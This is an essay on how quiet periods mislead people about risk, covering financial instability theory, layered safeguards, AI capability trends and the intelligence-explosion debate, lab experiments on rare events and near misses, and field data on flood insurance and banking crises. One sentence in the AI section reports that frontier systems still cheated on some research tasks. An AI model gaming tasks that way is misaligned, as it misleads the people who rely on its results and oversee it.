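Some sudden shifts give no warning signal. According to Scheffer and colleagues, this may be because of a rare extreme event, a fast change in outside conditions or a record too short to reveal a trend. They add that perturbations often tip a system well before it reaches the critical point, so even a real signal does not show when the shift will happen. In financial markets, prices sometimes become unusually steady before a crash.

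### Calm that breeds risk-taking

Economists explain that steadiness by arguing that calm changes how much people borrow. The American economist Hyman Minsky sorted borrowers into three groups. Suppose three landlords each collect $100,000 a year in rent and owe $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, all at 4% interest. The first pays $40,000 in interest and can repay the loan in instalments from what is left, which Minsky called hedge finance. The second can pay the $80,000 in interest but has to take out a new loan whenever the old one falls due (speculative finance). The third owes $120,000 in interest and has to borrow or sell property to pay it (Ponzi finance, after the swindler Charles Ponzi). If interest rates rise to 6%, the second landlord also owes $120,000 in interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower, even though his rent and debt haven't changed.

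In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, Minsky (1992) argued that an economy dominated by hedge finance tends to correct its own disturbances, while one with a lot of speculative and Ponzi finance tends to amplify them. He claimed that economies move from the stable kind to the unstable kind over long periods of prosperity. Lenders profit from lending and keep inventing new ways to do it. In the simplest version of his model, total profits equal total investment, so while businesses keep borrowing to invest, they generate the profits that repay earlier loans, which makes the repayment record look good. When credit tightens, borrowers who cannot pay have to sell assets, which lowers prices and gets other borrowers into trouble.

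Minsky called these claims theorems, but the 1992 paper doesn't prove them. It also says that governments can limit the damage, which he thought they had done since the 1930s, though with more inflation as a result. Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov built a related idea into a formal model in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). In their model, specialist investors borrow to buy assets and decide how much to borrow based on the risk, so they borrow more when shocks from outside the financial system become smaller. Once losses force them to sell, the sales push prices down and cause further losses. This internal risk persists in a crisis even when outside shocks are very small, which Brunnermeier and Sannikov called the volatility paradox.

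In a simplified example, a bank holds enough capital to survive a fall in asset prices four times the typical yearly movement. If prices typically move by 5%, it needs capital worth 20% of its assets, and a 5% fall costs it a quarter of that capital. When the typical movement drops to 1%, the bank cuts its capital to 4% of its assets. By its own rule it is as safe as before, but a 5% fall, which used to be ordinary, now wipes out all its capital.

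The investors in the Brunnermeier and Sannikov model understand the risk of a crisis, but none of them takes into account that their own forced sales would hurt the others. Calm could therefore be harmful even if people judge risks correctly in calm years. The argument requires calm to increase exposure, which is easier to imagine for a bank that can double its borrowing in a month than for a dam.

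### Safeguards that decay behind one another

Sea urchins protected Caribbean coral reefs by eating the algae that compete with coral, but few people noticed this until the urchins were gone. Overfishing and pollution put the reefs under growing stress in the 1960s and 1970s. When a hurricane damaged them in 1981, the corals appeared to recover as usual, and people thought the reefs were resilient. Within a few years, a disease killed almost all the urchins, algae took over, and the corals collapsed. Dakos (2011) wrote in *Expecting the Unexpected* that the change had still not reversed. The recovery in 1981 was evidence of how the reefs responded to hurricanes, but it didn't show what would happen without the urchins.

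In *Human error: models and management* (2000), the British psychologist James Reason described the same weakness in organisations. He pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from mistakes made on the spot, and others from what he called latent conditions, such as poor design or understaffing, which can lie dormant for years.

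Decay is hard to see in this model because the barriers' failure rates multiply. If a chemical plant has four independent barriers and each fails 10% of the time, one dangerous event in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each fails half the time, one in 16 does. With ten dangerous events a year, the plant goes from one accident every 1,000 years to one about every 19 months.

The accident record is misleading when only some of the barriers have failed. Suppose that two of the four have stopped working and the other two work as well as ever. One event in 100 now causes an accident, a hundred times as many as before, yet the plant still has a 60% chance of getting through the next five years without one. Its accident record would hardly reveal the problem, but a log of which barrier stopped each event would reveal it within months, because the two failed barriers would never appear in it.

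The figure of 1 in 10,000 also depends on the barriers failing independently. If a power cut disables all four in 1% of dangerous events, at least 1 in 100 dangerous events will end in an accident, however reliable the barriers are otherwise. Decay isn't inevitable either, since inspectors can test a barrier without waiting for an accident. Reason's picture is better as a reminder to run these tests than as a theory of accidents, because it can describe almost any accident afterwards but doesn't predict which holes will open or how fast.

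### Does AI progress look sudden?

AI companies also use layers of safeguards, but some of those layers are AI systems, which may share weaknesses with the systems they check. The debate about sudden harm from AI, however, is mostly about the speed of progress, and how fast progress appears depends partly on the unit used to measure it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with around every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected a flaw that had inflated some recent values by up to 20%. Other estimates in 2026 put the doubling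 time at about four months.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Later data, up to September 2026, gave 14 points a year. The rise since April 2024 has been linear rather than explosive.

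The two measures are compatible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the task length doubled almost six times and the index rose by 24 points, so each doubling corresponded to about four points. At four points per doubling, a rise of 14 or 15 points a year means a doubling every three to four months, close to what METR found. Equal steps on the index stand for equal ratios of task length, as equal steps on the decibel scale stand for equal ratios of sound intensity.

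Neither scale measures harm. If some kind of damage becomes possible only when a system can carry out a month-long project alone, that harm can begin suddenly even while the line on Epoch's graph stays straight. If harm instead rises a little with every point, there will be many small incidents before any large one. Under METR's measure, a system counts as capable of a task even if it fails half the time, which is too unreliable for most jobs but may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

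Projections of the length of tasks AI systems can complete depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. In spring 2026 METR put the task length of the best system it had tested at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not measure longer times reliably. Starting from 16 hours, task length would reach about six weeks of human work by mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months, about ten months of work if it doubled every four months, and about four years if it doubled every three months.

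### The dispute over how fast AI's effects will arrive

A much faster rise is possible if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. The 22 researchers who wrote it include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who are well placed to know the subject but also have a stake in it. Better software lets a company run more or better automated researchers on the same computers, and those researchers improve the software further. But good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The ratio between these two effects is r, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

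Chan and colleagues take central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from work on three areas of AI research. On average, these estimates imply that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next four take 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. After three doublings, which take more than ten months, progress is only a little more than twice as fast as at the start, but after 17 months it is more than ten times as fast.

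The result depends heavily on r. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1. If r were 0.8, the same nine doublings would take more than six years, and the last one would take over a year. Chan and colleagues also point out that the estimates come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make r too high. The formula cannot hold for long, because it leads to infinite software quality after about 19 months. They accept that real limits would intervene well before then.

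They also discuss obstacles other than the shortage of ideas. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Some tasks may resist automation. A large training run can take three months or more, which is hard to reconcile with doublings every two weeks unless most improvements come without training a new system. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. That level would be a kind of tipping point, but critical slowing down would not help detect it, because AI progress has no normal state to which it returns after a disturbance.

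The Brookings commentary, from July 2025, considered all of this remote. It said that the scaling of training had hit a wall, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at a technician's level. Both claims are now outdated. Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate, and by September 2026 Chan and colleagues reported that the best systems completed AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. By Anthropic's own figures, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The systems still cheated on some tasks and failed at others that experienced researchers can do. Exponential growth must end at some point, but that was never evidence that the end was near.

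Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger argument for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because theirs doesn't require laboratory progress to stall. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect it to take decades. Electric motors, for example, did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, roughly forty years after the first power stations.

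Chan and colleagues accept part of this, saying that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But the loop they describe runs inside AI companies, which are the keenest adopters of their own products and don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits and many of the harms without slowing the loop.

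The disagreement is then about which harms require widespread adoption of AI. Mass unemployment does, because employers must first reorganise work around AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale is plausible for harms of that kind. An engineered virus could spread without such adoption. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence could both operate at AI speed, although the defenders' organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

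## Experiments on how people learn when nothing goes wrong

People can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a quiet period should lower their estimate of a risk. Psychologists have measured how far people's choices actually shift. Unlike researchers who study real disasters, they know the true odds, because they set them in the laboratory.

For decades, researchers told participants the odds in most of these experiments, asking them to choose, for example, between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. The best-known account of the results is prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. That would make people too cautious about rare disasters, contrary to the claim that quiet periods lead them to underestimate risk. But people deciding whether to back up a computer or cross a busy street rarely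 know the odds and can rely only on their own experience.

### Told the odds, or left to find out

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two situations by giving 100 students at the Technion in Israel a set of simple gambles. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one random outcome from the gamble behind that button. These students could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six choices below, so every percentage is based on 25 people.

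| Option A | Option B | Chose A when told the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

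In every row, the rarest outcome had less influence on the students who sampled. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the second row could plausibly be due to chance. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap: people give rare events more weight when someone tells them the odds than when they learn from their own experience.

The choice in the third row most resembles a quiet period. The sure loss of 3 is like an insurance premium, and the 10% chance of losing 32 is like the risk of fire that it covers. Of the students who knew the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled.

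This was largely because the students had stopped clicking too soon. The median student drew 15 times, or about seven times from each button. In seven draws, a 10% event fails to appear 48% of the time. In the third row, 12 of the 25 students saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as its odds implied, six (46%) gambled. That is not far from the 36% among students who knew the odds, though 13 people are too few to establish much.

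Across all six choices, students met the rare event less often than its odds implied in 78% of cases. This is normal for small samples of a rare event. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, they will see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never, and about 323 will see it three times or more. The people who see it often bring the average up to two. Similarly, if a town's river has a 10% chance of flooding each year, someone who has lived there for seven years has a nearly 50% chance of never having seen it flood.

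By the 5% standard behind the rule of three, seven draws without a loss are compatible with a 35% chance of a loss on the next draw. The students who gambled after a clean run treated it as much stronger evidence than that. Students also gave more weight to their later draws. The average payoff in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Favoring recent draws also leads people to underweight rare events, since these are unlikely to have happened recently.

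However, the students had little reason to be careful. A loss of 32 points cost them 64 cents, and on average the gamble in the third row cost only 0.2 points more than the premium, less than half a cent. The gap also doesn't show which group was wrong. Hertwig and colleagues used the example of a childhood vaccine that causes a seizure in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one, and is relaxed about the vaccine. Parents who read the figure may be more worried, but the doctor's calm fits the risk better.

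### What is left when the samples are fair

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, gathered 80 data sets from experiments of this kind, with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was much smaller than 36 points. It was 9.7 points when they counted how often people chose as if the rare event mattered less, and 13.4 when they counted how often choices departed from the predictions of prospect theory.

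These averages combine two kinds of choice. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second. Decisions about precautions usually resemble the first kind, because people weigh a certain loss against an uncertain one, so the 20-point gap is probably more relevant to them.

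Small samples were again the main cause. The median participant drew 20 times, and in 36% of cases participants never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. They trusted their samples too much, but they used them sensibly. When an outcome was missing from their sample, they chose the option that had paid best so far 89% of the time.

Higher stakes led people to sample more. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, participants playing for ten times the usual money drew 33 times instead of 11, but a 13-point gap remained. Mood also affected how much people sampled. Participants whom researchers had made fearful drew about 45 times in each of two studies, while happy participants drew 28 times in one and six in the other.

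It is unclear whether an unbroken run of identical outcomes also makes people stop looking, though it would matter a great deal for quiet periods if it did. Two studies seem to show this effect. In one, people who had seen outcomes vary drew 15 times, while those who had seen no variation drew three times. But people who draw more often are also more likely to see variation, so the cause could run the other way. Across their whole collection, Wulff and colleagues found no sign that people sampled more from gambles with more variable payoffs.

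Small samples do not explain the whole gap. In studies that reduced or removed the sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with individual results from 3.5 to 26.1. Some of the smallest gaps came from studies that gave each person in the description group the exact frequencies that someone else had experienced. That method is flawed because if the person drawing never got the 32, the person reading the description has to choose between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and everyone takes the 3.

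Wulff and colleagues therefore picked out 3,681 choices in which a person's own draws closely matched the true odds, and the gap remained. So even people who have seen rare events about as often as the odds predict seem to give them less weight than people who have read the odds. It is unclear whether this is because people give more weight to recent events. Of 21 studies that looked for such an effect, ten found it, nine found no effect and two found that early events counted for more.

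### "It almost happened" and "it did not happen"

A period without accidents can still contain near misses. Feynman used the Shuttle's damaged seals as evidence that the risk was high, but many people conclude from a near miss that the risk is low.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. The NASA participants did this too, so professional knowledge was not enough to prevent it.

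In a second experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day how much risk to take with its wheels. They all saw the same failure data. According to the Dillon and Tinsley supplement, one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. This group took more risk, even though the paragraph described times when the rover could have been lost.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, asked members of the public and professional risk analysts how much flood insurance they would buy and whether they would leave before a hurricane. Some participants had a past near miss and others did not. According to a press release on Newswise, those with a near miss chose less insurance, and sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. This was true of the risk analysts as well as the public.

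The researchers regard this as a mistake, because the near misses were due to chance and everyone had the same information about the risk. With a real house, getting through a storm undamaged can be evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose half of the houses on a coast are sheltered, with a 5% chance of damage in each storm, and half are exposed, with a 45% chance. Owners who don't know which kind they have face a 25% chance of damage in their first storm. After three storms without damage, the chance falls to about 12%, so they are right to worry less. But if the three storms turned away before reaching the coast, they are no more evidence of safety than the chemical plant's years at low pressure, and the chance is still 25%. Owners are mistaken if they worry less in this case too.

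Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Their three settings were a household in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

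When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, people may count it as a success because the city was undamaged, or as a narrow escape because they think about what the storm would have done at full strength. They are more likely to see a narrow escape when there are details of harm, such as a tree crushing an empty car on the next street.

In *Close encounters*, an article for disaster planners, Dillon suggests that near misses change how dangerous an event feels rather than how likely people think it is. If she is right, the participants accepted the same odds and prepared less, whereas the owner of a sheltered house might have revised the odds. She compares the "almost happened" group with people who had read about a harmless escape, so a vivid account may only undo the complacency, without making people more careful than they were at first.

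People also differ in how they tend to view near-misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale for this tendency, developed with 298 online participants. Scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss scenario, so the wording of the event explains only part of their response.

Almost all of this evidence comes from imagined disasters. Hurricane Dorian provided a real case in 2019, when it was forecast to hit Florida as a Category 5 storm but never made landfall there. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 871 residents of flood-prone areas as the storm approached, and of 255 of them again several months later. The residents were less worried about flooding after the near miss. This fits the laboratory results but adds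 little to them, because worry would have fallen anyway once the storm had gone, and the survey had no comparison group from a place that Dorian never threatened. Also, only 12% of the people contacted took part, and almost half of the participants were 65 or older.

According to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, Californians who came through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage tended to assume that aftershocks would not harm them either. Aftershocks are usually weaker than the main earthquake, so a house that survived the main earthquake will usually survive them too, but the assumption fails for a building that the main earthquake weakened.

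### Noticing the rare sign

The students with the buttons knew what they had drawn, but outside the laboratory people often have to decide whether they are looking at a sign of danger, and they look to each other for help.

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had male students fill in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Among students who sat with two actors who noticed the smoke and carried on writing, one in ten reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in three of eight groups. If the three had acted independently, at least one should have reported it in 98% of groups.

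The students who stayed put were not ignoring what they took to be a fire. In interviews afterwards they said that they had thought it was steam, or vapour from the air conditioning. Each saw two other people sitting calmly and took this as evidence that nothing was wrong, while his own calm misled them in the same way. Three calm people seem like three separate judgments, but none of them had judged the smoke independently. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, later applied the experiment to that field.)

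The groups were small, and smoke from a vent is an ambiguous sign of danger. Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed later experiments and found that other people's presence discouraged action less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. This suggests that other people's calm misleads most while the signs are still unclear.

Airport screeners look at thousands of bags that contain no weapon. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they stopped searching each new picture sooner.

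In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed this explanation. They suspected that the volunteers had got used to pressing "no" and often realised their error just too late. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that the effect persisted in a more difficult search. Pressing the wrong key therefore explains some of the original result, especially when the target is easy to see.

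The strongest support comes from a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added test cases to the clinic's ordinary work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session in which half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of this change is sound reasoning. Suppose that a faint shadow is 20 times as likely to appear if there is a cancer as if there is none. If half of the patients have cancer, the shadow means a 95% chance of cancer. If one in 100 has it, the same shadow means a 17% chance. A radiologist who treats the two shadows alike will send many healthy women for further tests. Searching for less time is harder to defend, because it leaves some of the evidence unexamined. The total number of misses also falls as targets become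 rarer. With the rates from the luggage experiment, 1,000 pictures produce 35 misses when half contain a tool and only three when one in 100 does, but any particular weapon is more likely to get through during a quiet period.

### Growth and distance

An observer who notices the first signs of a steadily doubling hazard still has to judge how much time is left. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people a growing series of numbers, or a graph of one, and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. For example, each number in the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is about 2.7 times the last, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. An error of this size means answering less than 2,200. Neither explanations of exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow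 improved the answers.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had more success, in *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing*. In late March 2020, they found that Americans thought the virus's growth was closer to linear than it was. In two further experiments, a short instruction about the error raised both people's estimates and their support for social distancing. If cases double every three days, they multiply by 32 in 15 days, but someone who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line expects them to multiply by six.

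The researchers design these tasks so that growth continues. Outside the laboratory, growth is often closer to an S-shaped curve, so guessing low may serve people well most of the time.

A popular explanation for slow responses is that people ignore risks that feel psychologically distant, meaning that the harm seems far away in time or space, seems to happen to other people, or may not happen at all. If this explanation were right, a quiet period would be dangerous mainly because it makes harm feel remote, and vivid messages about local effects would be the solution.

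*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more prepared to act, even though most of them must have thought of those effects as far away. A survey also cannot show that feeling close to a problem causes concern, since worry may make the problem feel closer.

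In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed polls and experiments. Most people in the polls already saw climate change as something happening now and near them. In most of the experiments that made it seem closer, people did not become more willing to act. *A Systematic Review of the Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had measured psychological distance inconsistently. This makes weak results harder to interpret, and better measures might detect an effect.

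On this evidence, the popular claim is poorly supported, at least for climate change. People can feel that a risk is close and still do little, because action is expensive or because one person's effort seems to make no difference. Distance isn't needed to explain the laboratory gambles either. The students who risked a loss of 32 were going to play within minutes, and they took the risk because they had rarely or never seen the loss.

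### Warnings that come to nothing

People learn readily from what they have seen, so repeated false alarms should teach them to ignore warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Over a series of winter nights, participants saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to pay for salt on a town's roads. If they did not pay and the roads froze, they lost much more than the salt would have cost. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that turned out too warm for ice.

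When false alarms were very common, people followed the advice less and made worse decisions, so the cry-wolf effect is real. But a modest reduction in false alarms made no significant difference, and a very low rate also led to poor decisions. To avoid nearly all false alarms, an adviser usually has to stay silent on some nights that turn out icy. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped most, improving both people's trust in the advice and their decisions.

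A probability is useful here because good advice can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that salt costs $1,000 a night and an icy road costs $6,000. Salt is then worth buying whenever the chance of ice is above 17%. On nights just above that level, correct advice to salt is followed by a warm night five times out of six. People who see only "salt" or "no salt" will conclude that the adviser is hopeless, but a forecast of "20% chance of ice" lets them recognise that they should expect four warm nights out of five.

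Evidence from real evacuations is somewhat reassuring. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home for Hurricane Bertha, which then hit North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that season, the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions, according to a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon cites. This finding fits poorly with Dillon's own experiments, since Bertha was also a near miss for South Carolina. One false alarm may be too few to damage trust, and residents had a new forecast to consider as well as their memories of the last one.

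### From gambles to institutions

An engineering firm or a regulator could be better or worse at learning from calm than a student choosing between two buttons. Its main advantage is that it can pool experience. In the choice that offered a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32, but the other seven did. If the 25 had shared their results, each would have had roughly 175 draws to learn from, and the chance that so many draws would all miss a 10% event is about one in 100 million. Airlines and hospitals can pool experience in an accident database. This turns many people's experience into a description, and people tend to give rare events more weight when they read a description than when they learn from their own experience.

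The database contains only the near misses that people report. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, on faults in two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor, and more likely when it put safety ahead of other goals. The students could always see when a button gave them a bad draw, but an organisation can have the fewest near misses on file when it has become most careless. Researchers who study near misses in airline records face the same problem.

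Incentives can also lead an institution to take risks that nobody in it has misjudged. Suppose a plant has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and its manager stays for three years. The manager has an 86% chance of leaving before an accident happens, and might cut the maintenance budget despite knowing the odds exactly. Better statistics would not change that decision, but a rule that held the manager accountable for near misses might. Tinsley likewise attributes organisations' failure to learn from near misses partly to bad leadership and partly to more basic psychology.

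The gambles also do not test two of the four claims about calm. The students' choices could not change the odds behind the buttons, so the experiments cannot show whether calm increases the actual risk, as it does when a bank responds to calm markets by borrowing more. They also cannot show whether harm can outpace people's response, because each gamble ended with a single payment.

Even the experiments on watchfulness mostly test one person at a time, whereas institutions make decisions in meetings. One engineer may remember last year's leak as proof that the backup valve works, while another remembers it as a near-explosion. Dillon considers it an open question which memory prevails when such people decide together.

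## Field data on what people and markets do in quiet years

The students in the gambling experiments played for small sums, against odds that the researchers set. Records of insurance sales, bank shares and airline incidents cover millions of decisions about large sums or people's lives, and some of the records span many decades. But researchers can't hold other factors constant in these records, so most of the results have more than one possible explanation.

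### Flood insurance after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes floods. Since 1968 the federal government has offered separate flood cover in one-year contracts, so households decide every year whether to keep it. The price hardly changes after a flood, and public maps and decades of records describe the risk in most places. If homeowners used that information, few would change their decision after one more flood.

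Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched flood insurance sales records with federal disaster declarations from 1990 to 2007, when 92% of the counties he studied had at least one major flood. He compared each community's cover with its level in the year before a flood, allowing for changes across its state. Cover was flat before the flood, rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then declined, and after nine years he could no longer detect any effect. Most households did not change their cover during either the rise or the decline.

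Bayes' rule can explain a rise after a flood, but it can't easily explain the decline. Suppose a county had five floods in 50 years and then has a sixth the next year. A homeowner who counts every year equally now puts the yearly risk at 6 in 51, or 11.8%. After a dry year, the estimate would have been 5 in 51, or 9.8%. Nine more dry years would bring the two estimates to 10.0% and 8.3%, so the gap would shrink only from 2.0 points to 1.7. For a forgetful homeowner, who gives each year 80% of the weight of the year after it, the gap starts at 20 points and falls below three after nine years. When Gallagher simulated both kinds of learning, the best match to the insurance records was always a forgetful version.

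The records count policies per community, so they don't show whether the same people who bought cover after a flood later dropped it. Some may have moved away, and newcomers may know only about the floods since they arrived. Gallagher found that a model in which 5.5% of residents are replaced each year and no one forgets past floods could also fit the data. His direct evidence for this is mixed, since cover fell back faster in towns with growing populations, but counties with many newcomers did not differ reliably from the rest. New flood defences are a less likely explanation for the decline, because most large works were complete by 1980 and cover rose and fell in the same way after the next flood in the same place.

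It is also unclear whether people make the mistake in the quiet years or in their reaction to the flood. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more cover, with a rise about a third as large as in the flooded communities. The rise was the same near the flood and far from it, in markets that can stretch for hundreds of miles, and was no larger where the flooded county had a similar flood history. Some of these buyers were probably responding to the news coverage rather than to new information about their own risk. Gallagher still thinks that forgetting past floods leads people to buy too little cover, but notes that most of them pay 30–40% more than their expected losses, so a household that can afford to repair its own flood damage may reasonably decline.

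Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, followed individual policies between 2001 and 2009. For three of the purchase years, the table shows the share of policies still in force.

| Year bought | New policies | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% | 29% |
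| 2003 | 1,186,000 | 77% | 65% | 57% | 44% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% | not yet known |

Many of the 2006 buyers signed up after Hurricane Katrina, when the total number of policies grew by 14.3%, compared with at most 4% in the other years. More than half of these new policies had lapsed within three years. Households in high-risk areas dropped their cover about as quickly as those elsewhere.

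Moving house explains part of this. About 16% of Americans had moved within the previous year, which could account for up to three-fifths of the policies that lapsed in the first year. But the typical household stayed in its home for five or six years and kept its policy for only two to four. Tight budgets may also contribute. So may lax enforcement by mortgage lenders, who are supposed to require cover in high-risk areas, although Gallagher calculated from government figures that 97% of buyers bought by choice.

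These lapses don't show that calm caused people to cancel, because almost everyone went without a flood. Where the risk is 1% a year, 97% of households get through three years without one. Households that made a claim in their first year kept their policies no longer, on average, than the others. Those with small claims kept them longer, while those with very large claims dropped them sooner, perhaps because the house was no longer fit to live in. If a lack of floods were the main reason for cancelling, a claim should have made more difference.

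### Calm markets and banking crises

Lending more in calm years could make a banking crisis more likely, as Minsky argued, whereas cancelling a flood policy does not make a flood more likely. In *Learning from History* (2018), Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer tested Minsky's idea with stock prices from 60 countries and a list of 259 banking crises. They compared the volatility of each country's monthly stock returns, meaning the size of the ups and downs, with a slow-moving trend. They estimated the trend for each year using only data available by then, so hindsight could not make a period look unusually calm.

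Danielsson and colleagues found that volatility below its trend predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not, after they controlled for income, inflation, government debt and political institutions. When volatility averaged one percentage point below trend over five years, the chance of a crisis starting in the following year was 1.01 points higher. That is a large increase relative to the usual risk, since a typical rich country has had a banking crisis once every 37 years, or 2.7% a year. Volatility typically strays about three points from its trend, and falling that far below it would roughly double the risk, to 5.7%, if the effect is linear. Even then, predicting a crisis in every such year would be wrong 94% of the time.

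The length of the calm also mattered. The same one-point shortfall added 0.64 points to the risk when Danielsson and colleagues looked back over one year, 1.01 over five, and 0.84 over ten. They suggest that imbalances need a few years to build up, and that after a decade people see low volatility as normal and stop adding to their risks. Countries that had suffered a crisis in the previous five years were less likely to have another. Recent harm may make people careful, but the closure of the weakest banks during a crisis could also contribute.

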